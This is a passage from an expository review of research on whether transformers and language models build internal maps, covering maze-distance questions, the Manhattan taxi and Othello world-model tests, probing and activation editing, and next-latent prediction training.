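DeepSeek was close to chance on the first three questions, averaging 54%, 56% and 51%, and then reached 78% on the fourth, which was a repeat. The likely reason is the answer format, which asked for "True/False" and then an explanation. If DeepSeek followed that format, it gave its first verdict before working out the distances in its explanation. By the fourth question, those distances were in the text, and it could use them to give the right verdict. If this is right, deleting the first explanation should bring DeepSeek back to about 50%. General practice doesn't explain the gain, since the third question showed no improvement.

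GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 70% to 42% on 9×9 mazes. It wasn't copying its first verdicts, and a score below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests that some replies were incomplete.

Li and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat each question as a separate event. This describes what Gemini wrote, but it isn't good evidence that Gemini had no map. The prompt required an explanation every time, and a written search is a valid explanation even if the model already had the answer. Repeating a calculation can also be sensible. Gemini's repeated answers were right more often than its first ones, so copying would have lowered its score. The repetition does show that Gemini didn't rely on the text of its earlier answer when it could have.

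Editing the earlier answer would be a better test, as with the written search. If changing a distance from 6 to 8 in the first explanation also changes the later verdict, the model is using the text, even if the two explanations share little wording.

### Distances that don't combine

Li and colleagues also asked three questions about each maze: whether the top-left corner is closer to the centre than to the top-right corner, whether the bottom-right corner is closer to the centre than to the bottom-left corner, and whether the top-right corner is closer to the bottom-left corner or to the centre. This time, the prompt allowed the models to reuse earlier calculations.

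| Model | First question | Second question | Last question | Last question minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.8% | 77.6% | 80.8% | +2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.0% | 52.4% | 50.0% | −2.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 65.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 77.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% | −2.4 |

Li and colleagues treat a higher score on the last question as a sign that the model built on its earlier work. But with 250 mazes per model, chance alone could easily produce differences this small.

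The last question also needs the distances from the top-right corner to the bottom-left corner and to the centre, and neither of the other questions asks for them. If the top-left corner is 4 steps from the centre and 6 from the top-right corner, the distance from the top-right corner to the centre could be anything from 2 to 10. Li and colleagues point out that paths between opposite corners often pass through the centre, but in those cases the opposite corner must be farther away than the centre, so answering "no" requires no earlier calculation.

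A model could therefore do well on the last question by guessing from the geometry. The results on the largest mazes fit this explanation. At 9×9, Gemini scored 52% and 50% on the first two questions and 74% on the last.

GPT-5-mini's averages are misleading for another reason. It scored 92% or more on every question up to 6×6 but only 4% on every question at 9×9. Bad reasoning alone wouldn't produce a score that low on yes-or-no questions, so most of those replies probably contained no usable answer. The word overlap at that size was 0.99 and Llama's score was 0, which is consistent with replies that were blank or all failed in the same way.

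The replies contain some evidence of reuse. Gemini sometimes wrote that it had already found a distance in "the previous BFS", meaning its breadth-first search. The other three models, including Claude, never mentioned earlier results. On the repeated question, however, Claude had mentioned earlier results and Gemini had written out its searches again. Reuse therefore looks more like a response to the prompt than a fixed property of a model. A better test would ask for the distances from A to G and from G to H, and then from A to H, in a town where every route to H passes through G.

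### Learning a new task in a familiar world

Reuse can also happen in the weights, when training on one task makes another easier to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which the network has to learn something new about each place. A related test of the Manhattan taxi model instead checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place.

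The simplest world is a line of five positions, along which a walker steps left, steps right or stays put. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next step. They then gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, trained each network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and looked at the labels it gave to new step sequences. They repeated this 100 times with different labels. If a network has learned the line, it should give two sequences the same label when they end at the same position, but the labels should not consistently match when the sequences end at different positions.

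Write $\phi(x)$ for the position at the end of sequence $x$ and $\hat m(x)$ for the label the network gives it. The two quantities are

$$P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

and

$$P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Every network's top prediction for the next step had been legal 100% of the time, but a network could achieve that by predicting no movement at every step, since staying put is always legal.

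The results for the board game Othello are harder to explain away. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for a network that had not been trained on the game. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the other network's 0.84.

The networks seem to group positions by which moves are possible next. The three inner positions on the line allow the same steps, so a network barely needs to distinguish them to predict a legal next step. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct Othello boards, its boards often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. A model trained on routes could likewise learn which turns are possible at a junction without learning where the junction is.

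But the networks did transfer a good deal to other tasks. Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. Its accuracy at judging whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board rose from 85.5% to 96.5%. The network had learned something useful about the board, even though the labelling test found no sign that it had learned whole boards. Successful transfer therefore doesn't require a complete map. Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better labelling scores transferred better, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 over a handful of networks, and only the highest are convincing.

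Their best-known example uses planetary orbits instead of a map. A transformer learned to predict the orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict the gravitational forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also mostly did badly when given the positions and a few force values in a prompt, without further training. But the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the models also had to infer what they were predicting.

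### Learning a town from distances

Transfer looks much better in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), where the training was about places from the start. Xia, Chen and colleagues scattered 1,024 named places over a simulated area of 100 by 100 kilometres and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences giving the distance and direction between two places. When the training covered 80% of the pairs, the model's distances for the remaining pairs were off by 0.11% on average.

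The model's error of 0.11% is far too small for it to have copied those distances from similar sentences. A place's nearest neighbour is about 1.6 kilometres away on average, so using the neighbour's distance would give errors of around 3%, and the model would still have to know which places are neighbours. With only 40% of the pairs in training, the error rose to 2.63%, which makes copying from neighbours harder to rule out.

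Xia and colleagues then trained the model further on a different kind of question, whether a place lies inside a circle or triangle defined by other places. A quarter of the places never appeared in this extra training, but the model was still right about them 96% to 98% of the time. The extra training could teach the model what "inside" means but not where those places were, so it must have learned their positions from the original distances and directions. This is the strongest evidence of transfer in any of these experiments, though they don't report how often the correct answer was "no".

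Positions learned from routes also transferred to estimating distances. After some further training, a model first trained only on shortest routes could estimate distances between places held out of the further training, with an average error of 12%. Training on distances before the routes cut the error to 3%.

Xia and colleagues held out 200 places and trained the model on routes between these and the other 824, but never on a route between two of the 200. The model gave the exact shortest route for 83.6% of these unseen pairs. However, the training text contained routes from the starting place to many places near the goal, and routes to the goal from many places near the start, so the model could often have joined pieces of two routes it had seen. Joining them takes more than repeating one stored route, and it resembles Camp's mechanism of splicing replayed journeys, but it doesn't require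 a layout of the whole town.

When Xia and colleagues removed the 200 places entirely from the route training, the model had no route segments to combine, and it found none of the exact routes. Its routes still ended about 10 kilometres from the goal on average, compared with 50 for a model that had never learned the distances. The rough layout had carried over to the new task, but the model had not learned which roads led to those places.

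Forcing the model off its route gives similar evidence. Xia and colleagues took routes the model had got right and replaced one road with another partway through. The model then chose the next road correctly only 12% of the time. It recovered better at junctions where the training routes often turned, as we would expect of a model that joins familiar pieces of routes.

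## The Manhattan taxi model: good routes and a disputed map

The best-known model of a real city also fails after a forced wrong turn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. One model found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, but the street maps the team reconstructed from the models' routes contained impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside another model from the same study and found a nearly complete map. Much of the disagreement arises because this was not the model that found the good routes.

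### Learning a city from turns

The training text for each ride lists the origin, the destination, each turn as one of eight compass directions, and an end marker. It doesn't name the intersections in between, so a model can track the taxi's position only by inferring it from the moves. The city has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and a typical intersection has two legal exits.

Vafa and colleagues prepared three kinds of ride and trained a separate model on each:

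- Shortest paths: 2.9 million rides that take the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi journeys from early 2014.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million rides between such points, computed on 50 versions of the city with random traffic delays.
- Random walks: 91 million rides that start anywhere and make between 3 and 100 random moves.

The shortest-path model has 12 layers and 89 million parameters. The other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

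None of the models writes a chain of thought. Each turn is produced in one forward pass and is part of the answer, so the shortest-path model cannot write out a dead end and then discard it. All three models gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of test trips, which joined pairs of places that never appeared together in training. The noisy model's routes were also good, since 94% of them were the shortest in one of the 50 versions of the city.

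### Same place, same continuations

A legal next move is weak evidence that a model has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which seven columns each hold 1,000 disks and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, so a test has to look several moves ahead to show that the program isn't tracking the board.

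In a grid of four by four intersections with two-way streets, the routes "north, east" and "east, north" from the south-west corner end at the same intersection, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. The compression test checks this. The route "north, north, east" ends one block further north. All four directions are open at both intersections, so checking only the next move can't distinguish them. But continuing "north, north" is possible from the southern intersection and runs off the grid from the northern one. The distinction test checks whether a model accepts that continuation after "north, east" and rejects it after "north, north, east".

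Write $C(s)$ for the continuations that a model accepts after route $s$, meaning that it gives every move in them a probability above 1%. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the compression test requires

$$C(s_1) = C(s_2).$$

If they reach different places, let $\Delta_{\text{city}}$ be the continuations that the real streets allow after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ those that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The symbol $\partial$ keeps only the continuations that separate the two routes at their very last move. Then

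$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\partial\Delta_{\text{model}} \cap \Delta_{\text{city}}|}{|\partial\Delta_{\text{model}}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\partial\Delta_{\text{city}} \cap \Delta_{\text{model}}|}{|\partial\Delta_{\text{city}}|}.$$

Low precision means that the model sees differences where there are none, and low recall means that it misses real ones.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
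|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top next move is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The first two rows suggest that three models have good maps (the 100% scores are rounded), while the compression scores suggest that none do. But compression is a very strict test. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and failed the pair if any move fell below the 1% cut-off after the other. If each continuation has 60 moves, that makes 1,800 moves, so a model that missed one move in 2,500, at random, would fail about half of its pairs. The random-walk model's scores are consistent with this, since it scored 100% when the test covered only the next move and 50% with full continuations.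 The two shortest-path models also did badly on distinction, which the strictness of the compression test doesn't explain.

The scores also depend on the probability cut-off for accepting a move. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.99 but reduced its distinction recall to 0.11, because even moves to which the model gave very low probabilities then counted as accepted.

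### Streets that cannot exist

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes imply. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced them on the real street plan. Wherever a route took a turn that doesn't exist, their algorithm added a street, chosen to keep as many of the later moves valid as possible. In the main version, added streets could be at most half a mile long, and the algorithm could give each intersection at most four exits. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that set off in one direction but led in another, and streets that would have to pass over others.

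A model that knew the city perfectly might still have produced such a map by making a few mistakes. To check, the team took valid routes and changed one random turn in 20% of them, matching the random-walk model's error rate on these trips. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. This rules out randomly scattered errors as the explanation, but not errors with a pattern. For example, if the taxi is at one intersection while the model's internal state places it at another a few blocks away, the model may make moves that fit the wrong intersection, and the algorithm then has to add a nonexistent street to account for them.

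### One wrong turn

In the detour test, the models had to drive while the experimenters replaced some of their moves with random legal ones. The experimenters always left a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of rides that still gave a valid route:

| Share of moves replaced | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | at least 99% |
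| 10% | 8% | 3% | at least 99% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

An adversarial version substituted the legal move that the model ranked lowest. With 75% of moves replaced this way, the random-walk model completed 51% of rides.

In the 1% row, the shortest-path model completed 69% of rides, which is about the share expected to meet no detour at all. The shortest routes average about 38 moves, and a ride of that length has a 68% chance ($0.99^{38}$) of meeting none. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a similar model on the same routes and made sure that each replacement move differed from the model's first choice. Their model completed 69.2% of 1,000 rides. A single wrong turn therefore seems to make these models fail on nearly every route.

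This could happen because the model has no map from which to find a new route. It could also happen because a model trained only on shortest paths has never seen a ride with a wrong turn, so a detour makes the text unfamiliar. The compression test has the same problem, because the routes to the shared intersection were random walks. These tests can't distinguish a missing map from one the model fails to use in unfamiliar conditions.

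### Reading and editing the taxi's position

Beckmann and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by examining the random-walk model's internal states. For each intersection $v$, they averaged the states from many rides at the moment the taxi was there, giving $c_v$, and subtracted the overall average $\bar c$:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar c.$$

They call $u_v$ the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current state. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection 99.7% of the time. It read 99.6% of intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits.

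To find out whether the model uses this position, they edited it. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. With the taxi at X, they changed the state $h$ at layer 11 to

$$h' = h - 1.5\,u_X + 1.5\,u_T.$$

The text still placed the taxi at X, but if the model relies on the encoded position, it should make the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 such cases, compared with 8% after edits that used random intersections' features and 0% without an edit. In a test across the whole city, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the 4,202 intersections the team could test.

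The network also represents the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted one intersection's feature, gave the model a legal move, and checked which feature grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the feature for the correct next intersection, out of 4,516 candidates. They could also read an intersection's complete set of legal moves from its feature in 99.4% of cases.

The model keeps a running position instead of recounting the moves from the origin. On rides of about 30 moves, removing the position information from earlier states cut accuracy in reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. When only the last six positions were kept, accuracy was 91.7%.

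Together, these results nearly meet Shea's two requirements for a map: the internal structure mirrors the streets, and the system uses it. They also answer most of Guest and Martin's objection to probes. Although the researchers chose which quantity to look for, the taxi would turn as if it were at T only if something in the network used the encoded position.

### The goal compass

Reaching a destination requires more than information about the legal turns at an intersection. For that, the random-walk model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an internal record of the destination's direction.

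To find the compass, they took states from training rides and removed most of the differences due to the intersections. They then sorted the states into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination. To get one axis, they multiplied each group's average state, measured relative to the others, by the cosine of the group's bearing and added up the 16 results. They got the other axis the same way, using the sine.

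A state's position along these two axes gives an angle. On new rides, that angle differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1°. When the team set the angle to a chosen bearing and had the model generate up to 12 moves, the taxi's course also differed from the chosen bearing by a median of 18.1°.

They then removed the compass. At least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the model reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away on 23% of rides, down from 94%. Removing two random axes instead had no effect at that distance. The network therefore stores which moves are legal and which lead towards the goal separately enough that removing the second kind of information leaves the first nearly intact.

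Knowing which way the goal lies isn't enough to plan a route because, as in the eight-place town, a road that starts in the right direction may not lead there. The random-walk model's routes are also long, because it learned from rides that wander. In one test, its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest path. Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal state that controls this wandering. Pushing the state along it cut the average to 1.26 times the shortest length, but the share of rides ending at the destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. The model evidently had the information to produce much shorter routes than it normally did.

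### How overlapping features cause illegal turns

If the map is this good, something else must explain the impossible streets. The model's 4,516 intersection features mostly occupy 244 of the 1,600 dimensions of its internal state. That is too few dimensions for the features to all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap, which is called superposition. On average, a feature is only 48° from its nearest neighbour.

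Let $e_T$ be the true intersection's feature and $e_W$ a wrong one's, both scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. After subtracting the overall average, the state is

$$w\,e_T + n,$$

where $w$ is the strength of the true position signal and $n$ is everything else, at right angles to $e_T$. The true intersection then scores $w$ and the wrong one scores $cw + n \cdot e_W$. The wrong one comes out ahead if

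$$n \cdot e_W > (1-c)\,w.$$

Beckmann and colleagues measured a median signal strength of 360 in harmless slips and 171 in the most severe failures. With $c = 0.65$, a signal of 360 can withstand interference of up to 126, while a signal of 171 can withstand only 60.

Many slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar features. The researchers call this affordance packing (an affordance is an action that a situation allows). If the model confuses two such intersections, its next move is usually still legal, and it can then use the positions stored from earlier in the ride to correct the mistake.

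Worse errors come mainly from conditions that the model rarely met in training. A typical training ride started 9 moves from its destination, while the harder trips used to draw the street maps had a median distance of 32. The position signal weakens sharply when the taxi is at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from its destination. These conditions made up 0.1% of moments in training-type rides and 5.4% in the harder ones, but accounted for 57.4% of the harder rides that left the real streets. Clearing the interference from states just before an illegal turn removed 63% to 90% of the probability of illegal moves, depending on the type of failure.

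Adversarial detours create the same conditions because they repeatedly send the taxi away from its destination. A single forced move did not noticeably weaken the position signal, whereas the shortest-path model rarely recovers from one.

Beckmann and colleagues also traced most of the poor compression score to long continuations. In 146 pairs of routes, the model's state identified the correct shared intersection after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was up to four moves away. It fell to 0.17 at more than 60 moves, although the model still placed both routes at the right intersection, so a low score doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the shared place. A high score can mislead too, because a model in the earliest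 stage of training scored 0.40 even though fewer than 2% of its long rides stayed on real streets.

### Supplying the correct position

If weak position signals cause the errors, strengthening those signals should reduce the errors. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature to the state after every move and reran all three tests on the random-walk model. For the detour test, they used the adversarial version, with 75% of moves replaced.

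| Test | Without the repair | With the repair | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair only helps the model locate the taxi on the map it already has, without adding any streets, so the improvement is good evidence that the map was usable. But the experimenters had to supply the taxi's true position at every move, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Some detour failures also involve no illegal turn. In a separate run of 10,000 rides without the repair, the model stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. Poor localisation explains the illegal turns well but is less convincing as a full explanation of the failed detours.

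### Shortest routes from a poor map

The same measurements give a very different picture of the models trained on shortest paths.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where an edited position usually redirects the next move | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
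| Next intersection read correctly for a given move | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Complete set of legal moves read correctly | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering with the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Adversarial detour rides completed | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

All three models have a working compass, but only the random-walk model has a good map. The shortest-path model still gives the best routes, producing correct answers without a good map or any written search.

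The training data suggests how the model could find good routes. Its 2.9 million rides include an average of 640 to each destination, and at 38 moves each, those 640 rides make about 24,000 visits to the city's 4,580 intersections. The data could therefore contain most of the useful next moves towards a popular destination, even if it doesn't contain a particular trip from beginning to end. Combining these moves with the compass direction of the destination would produce good routes as long as the taxi stayed on paths like those in training. This method is close to storing a large collection of routes. It would also explain why the model fails so completely after one wrong turn, though no one has traced the mechanism in detail.

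A hidden search is harder to rule out. The model has 12 layers that it could use to look ahead before each turn. Such a search would need the street connections. The researchers' probe mostly couldn't recover these from the model's states, but a network may store them in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

The shortest-path model is also much smaller than the random-walk model and had far less data, so the noisy shortest-path model is a fairer comparison. It has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and processed more text in training, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, because it went through its rides five times. Its map is just as poor as the smaller model's. The kind of ride seems to matter most. Experiments on small grids also compare exploratory and goal-directed training.

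Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0. When the experimenters replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the model trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%. Championship games, like shortest paths, cover only a small part of the possible sequences of moves.

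### Why the original probe scored 91%

The original probe read the shortest-path model's position correctly 91% of the time, while the later analysis reports 12.7%, partly because the two figures measure different things. The 91% is an average over moments in the rides, so busy intersections can count many times. The 12.7% is the share of intersections where the reading is right on at least 90% of visits, so each intersection counts once. For example, if 80% of the moments occurred at busy intersections, where the probe was 97% accurate, and the rest at quiet ones, where it was 72% accurate, the average would be 92% even though every quiet intersection would miss the 90% standard.

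How accurately the taxi's position can be read from the model's states also depends on the method. A trained probe can use whatever combination of numbers best predicts the position, while an intersection's feature comes from a simple average. When Beckmann and colleagues tried both on the shortest-path model, the probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the original result, and the simple averages were right 53.9% of the time. The model's states therefore contain a good deal of information about the taxi's position.

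But the probe, though more accurate, was worse for controlling the model. Edits based on it redirected the next move in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for edits based on the averages and 2.5% with no edit. The probe may have picked up numbers that correlate with the position but have little effect on the next move. These figures also indicate that the shortest-path model has a partial map rather than none, and that this map has some influence on its moves, though much less than in the random-walk model.

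### What remains of the original conclusion

Vafa and colleagues wrote that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City." This claim holds up well for the two models trained on shortest paths. The later analysis of the models' internals confirms it without relying on the compression test.

Whether the random-walk model recovered the map depends on what "recovering" means. The formal definition is behavioural: a model recovers the map if, after every possible route, it accepts exactly the continuations that the streets allow. The random-walk model fails that standard, whatever is found inside the network. But the reconstructed street plan doesn't show that the model's internal map is incoherent, because it mixes errors in the map with errors in tracking the taxi's position on it.

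Their practical warning also holds. A model that gives a valid route on 99% of ordinary trips may still fail on a third or more of trips with heavy detours, even if its internal map is excellent.

Behavioural tests are also useful when no one has a list of true positions for searching a network's states. Vafa and colleagues applied the compression test to large language models by asking them about seating arrangements for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the proposed next clues consistently in only 21% of cases. The taxi results suggest caution about the cause, since GPT-4 may have formed no stable record of the arrangements, or it may have formed one and then made a mistake in checking a clue against it.

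### Training on the next internal state

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next move. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second task. A small extra network $f$ receives the model's current final-layer state $h_t$ and the next move $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the state that will follow:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

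Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{move}} + \lambda_1\, d\big(h_{t+1}, \hat h_{t+1}\big) + \lambda_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

The first term is the usual error in predicting moves. The second measures the distance between the real and predicted states, and the third compares the next-move probabilities that the two states produce. For the taxi rides, the extra network predicted up to eight steps ahead. The model doesn't need this network when giving routes.

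An ordinary transformer can look back at the whole ride, so it doesn't have to keep a complete summary in its latest state. The extra task requires such a summary. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model does both tasks perfectly, each state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The proof doesn't rule out that the state also contains other information. Two routes to the same intersection could still produce different states, so how well the model compresses the past has to be tested.

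Four versions of a 48-layer model were trained on the random walks. The ordinary version has 88 million parameters. Next-latent prediction raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes with 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. The reconstructed street plan had only a few false streets, most of them local. A model trained to predict several future moves at once also produced 95% valid routes with these detours, but its compression score was 0.64.

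These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested only trips of up to 50 moves. Even their ordinary model beat the original random-walk model's 0.50 and 74%. On the original versions of the tests, Beckmann and colleagues found much smaller gains from next-latent prediction. Compression rose from 0.523 to 0.556, and success with adversarial detours from 77.5% to 78.5%, which could be chance.

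The benefit is clearer in the internal measurements. A probe identified the correct next intersection for 94.8% of moves, up from 81.9%. This is to be expected, since the training rewards predicting the next state. On long rides, the model's state pointed to the wrong intersection at 0.24% of steps, down from 0.56%.

A related method helped much less with a model trained on shortest paths. Zhong and colleagues trained the model to predict eight moves ahead and to match its own later states. It gave valid routes on 99.8% of ordinary trips, but its compression score rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. When 1% of moves were replaced, it completed 73% of rides, up from 69%, so most wrong turns still made the route fail.

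## Stored links or a worked-out layout

The random-walk taxi model built its map over millions of rides and stores it in its weights. When a prompt describes a town, a model reads the description once and can record the town only in its internal states, either as separate links or as a worked-out layout. Small networks trained on grids seem to work out positions, while general-purpose language models seem mostly to keep separate links.

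### Three places and two links

Suppose a prompt reads "The museum is one street east of the library. The station is one street east of the museum. How far is the station from the library?"

With composition at query time, the model stores the two links separately. When the question arrives, it follows one link from the library to the museum and the other from the museum to the station, and adds the two steps. With composition while reading, the model gives each place a position as soon as the text mentions it. If $x$ is the number of streets east of the library, then

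$$x_{\text{museum}} = x_{\text{library}} + 1 = 1, \qquad x_{\text{station}} = x_{\text{museum}} + 1 = 2.$$

Answering the question then takes only a subtraction and doesn't involve the museum. Animals may do something similar when they track their location by adding up their own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration.

Both methods give the same answer, but the model joins the links between places at different times. If it waits for the question, it has only the few token positions afterward to join them, so questions about distant places are harder than questions about near ones. Joining them while reading makes all questions about equally easy, but the model has to place everything it reads about, including places nobody will ask about.

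Positions also suit some environments better than others. On a street grid, two numbers permanently specify a place's location. In the eight-place town, a later road can change the distance between places that the model has already read about. After the first six roads (A-B, A-C, B-D, C-E, D-F and E-G), F and G are six roads apart. The seventh road, F-G, makes them neighbours. The model's states at the earlier mentions of F and G are already fixed, so it must record the new distances at later tokens or wait until the question to join the roads.

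### Erasing the directions from a walk

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters) on text describing walks through 4×4 grids, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The 16 places in each grid had new two-letter names, so the models could learn the grid's shape in training but had to work out from each prompt which name belonged where.

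One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The other two learned to read a walk and then write a shortest path from a given start to a given goal. The first of these planners was trained on walks that visited every place exactly once. The researchers made the second by further training a copy of the first on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

To find out at which layer the random-walk model stops depending on the earlier directions, the researchers used walks that form a loop. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next place has to be aa, because the four moves cancel out. The researchers picked a layer and, just before it, set the states at every direction word except the last to zero. They left the states at the place names unchanged. The model should fail if the later layers still depend on the erased states, but it should still answer correctly if the earlier layers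 have already moved the information elsewhere.

For a loop of two moves, out and back, accuracy had fully recovered by layer 2, so the model seems to have an early shortcut for reversing its last move. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was close to zero when the researchers erased the directions in the early layers, but 100% when they erased them at layer 8 or later.

Layer 8 is also where a probe reads the coordinates of places best. The probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for, rises from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. If all 16 places count equally, 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 of a square in each direction. The internal directions for the two coordinates are almost exactly at right angles, like the axes of an ordinary map.

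The last two layers reorganise this layout. Places with the same available moves end up closer together, and the four central places merge into one group. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model. This grouping makes sense because the network has to end by predicting a move. It also means that a researcher who probed only the last layer could miss the map.

The erasure test has two weaknesses. Setting states to zero puts the network in a condition that never occurred in training, which may have caused some of the failures in the early layers, though it can't explain the success from layer 8 onwards. More seriously, the researchers left the last direction word intact. By layer 8, the model could have added up all the moves at that word, which would be composition at query time. The readable coordinates at the place names make composition while reading more likely,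 but nobody edited those coordinates to see whether the model's answer changed.

### How a network can add up a walk

On an open grid, adding up a walk is surprisingly easy. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes transformers with one or two layers that learned to predict random walks ending at a fixed point. Write $\Delta_i$ for the $i$th move, for example $(1,0)$ for a step to the right. If attention gives all $t$ moves so far the same weight, it produces their average:

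$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Delta_i = \left(\frac{x_t}{t}, \frac{y_t}{t}\right).$$

This is the walker's position divided by the number of moves. After the first attention layer, a probe could read these two numbers and $\log t$ from the network's states. Together they give the position exactly.

A network does not need to follow moves on a grid one step at a time, because they give the same total in any order. This shortcut does not work for a list of roads between arbitrarily named places. So if a network composes positions on a grid, that is weak evidence that it would do the same for the eight-place town.

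Recurrent networks such as LSTMs predicted the same walks equally well without a distinct stage at which the position appeared, so good prediction doesn't require such a stage either.

### The planners

When Baumgartner and colleagues erased the directions from the walk, their planners' accuracy recovered gradually across layers, with no sudden jump. Both planners continued to depend on the directions throughout the network. The researchers conclude that planners keep recomputing positions from the moves instead of using a finished map.

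The original planner also generalized poorly. It found a shortest path every time on its own task, but only 3.6% of the time between opposite edges of a 5×5 grid. Those paths need four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4×4 grid allows. The unfamiliar grid alone doesn't explain the failures, because the planner still solved 83% of problems on it when the start and goal were neighbours. The copy with further training found 78% of the edge-to-edge paths, but only 28.6% of paths of seven or eight moves, which are longer than any in its training.

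The random-walk model's 98.3% score on 5×5 grids was for predicting a single next step, while a planner has to get a whole path right. A model that is right on 98.3% of moves would get four in a row right about 93% of the time. A score of 3.6% on four moves corresponds to about 44% per move, so path length doesn't explain the gap. The choice of move might, because a planner has to choose a move that leads to the goal, while any legal move is acceptable on a random walk.

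The comparison of mechanisms has a similar problem. The researchers tested one model on closing loops and the others on planning paths, so the abrupt and gradual recoveries come from different tests. Training also differed in more than the kind of walk. The random-walk model learned from every word of the walk, while the planners learned only from the words of the path they wrote, so nothing directly rewarded the planners for tracking positions as they read.

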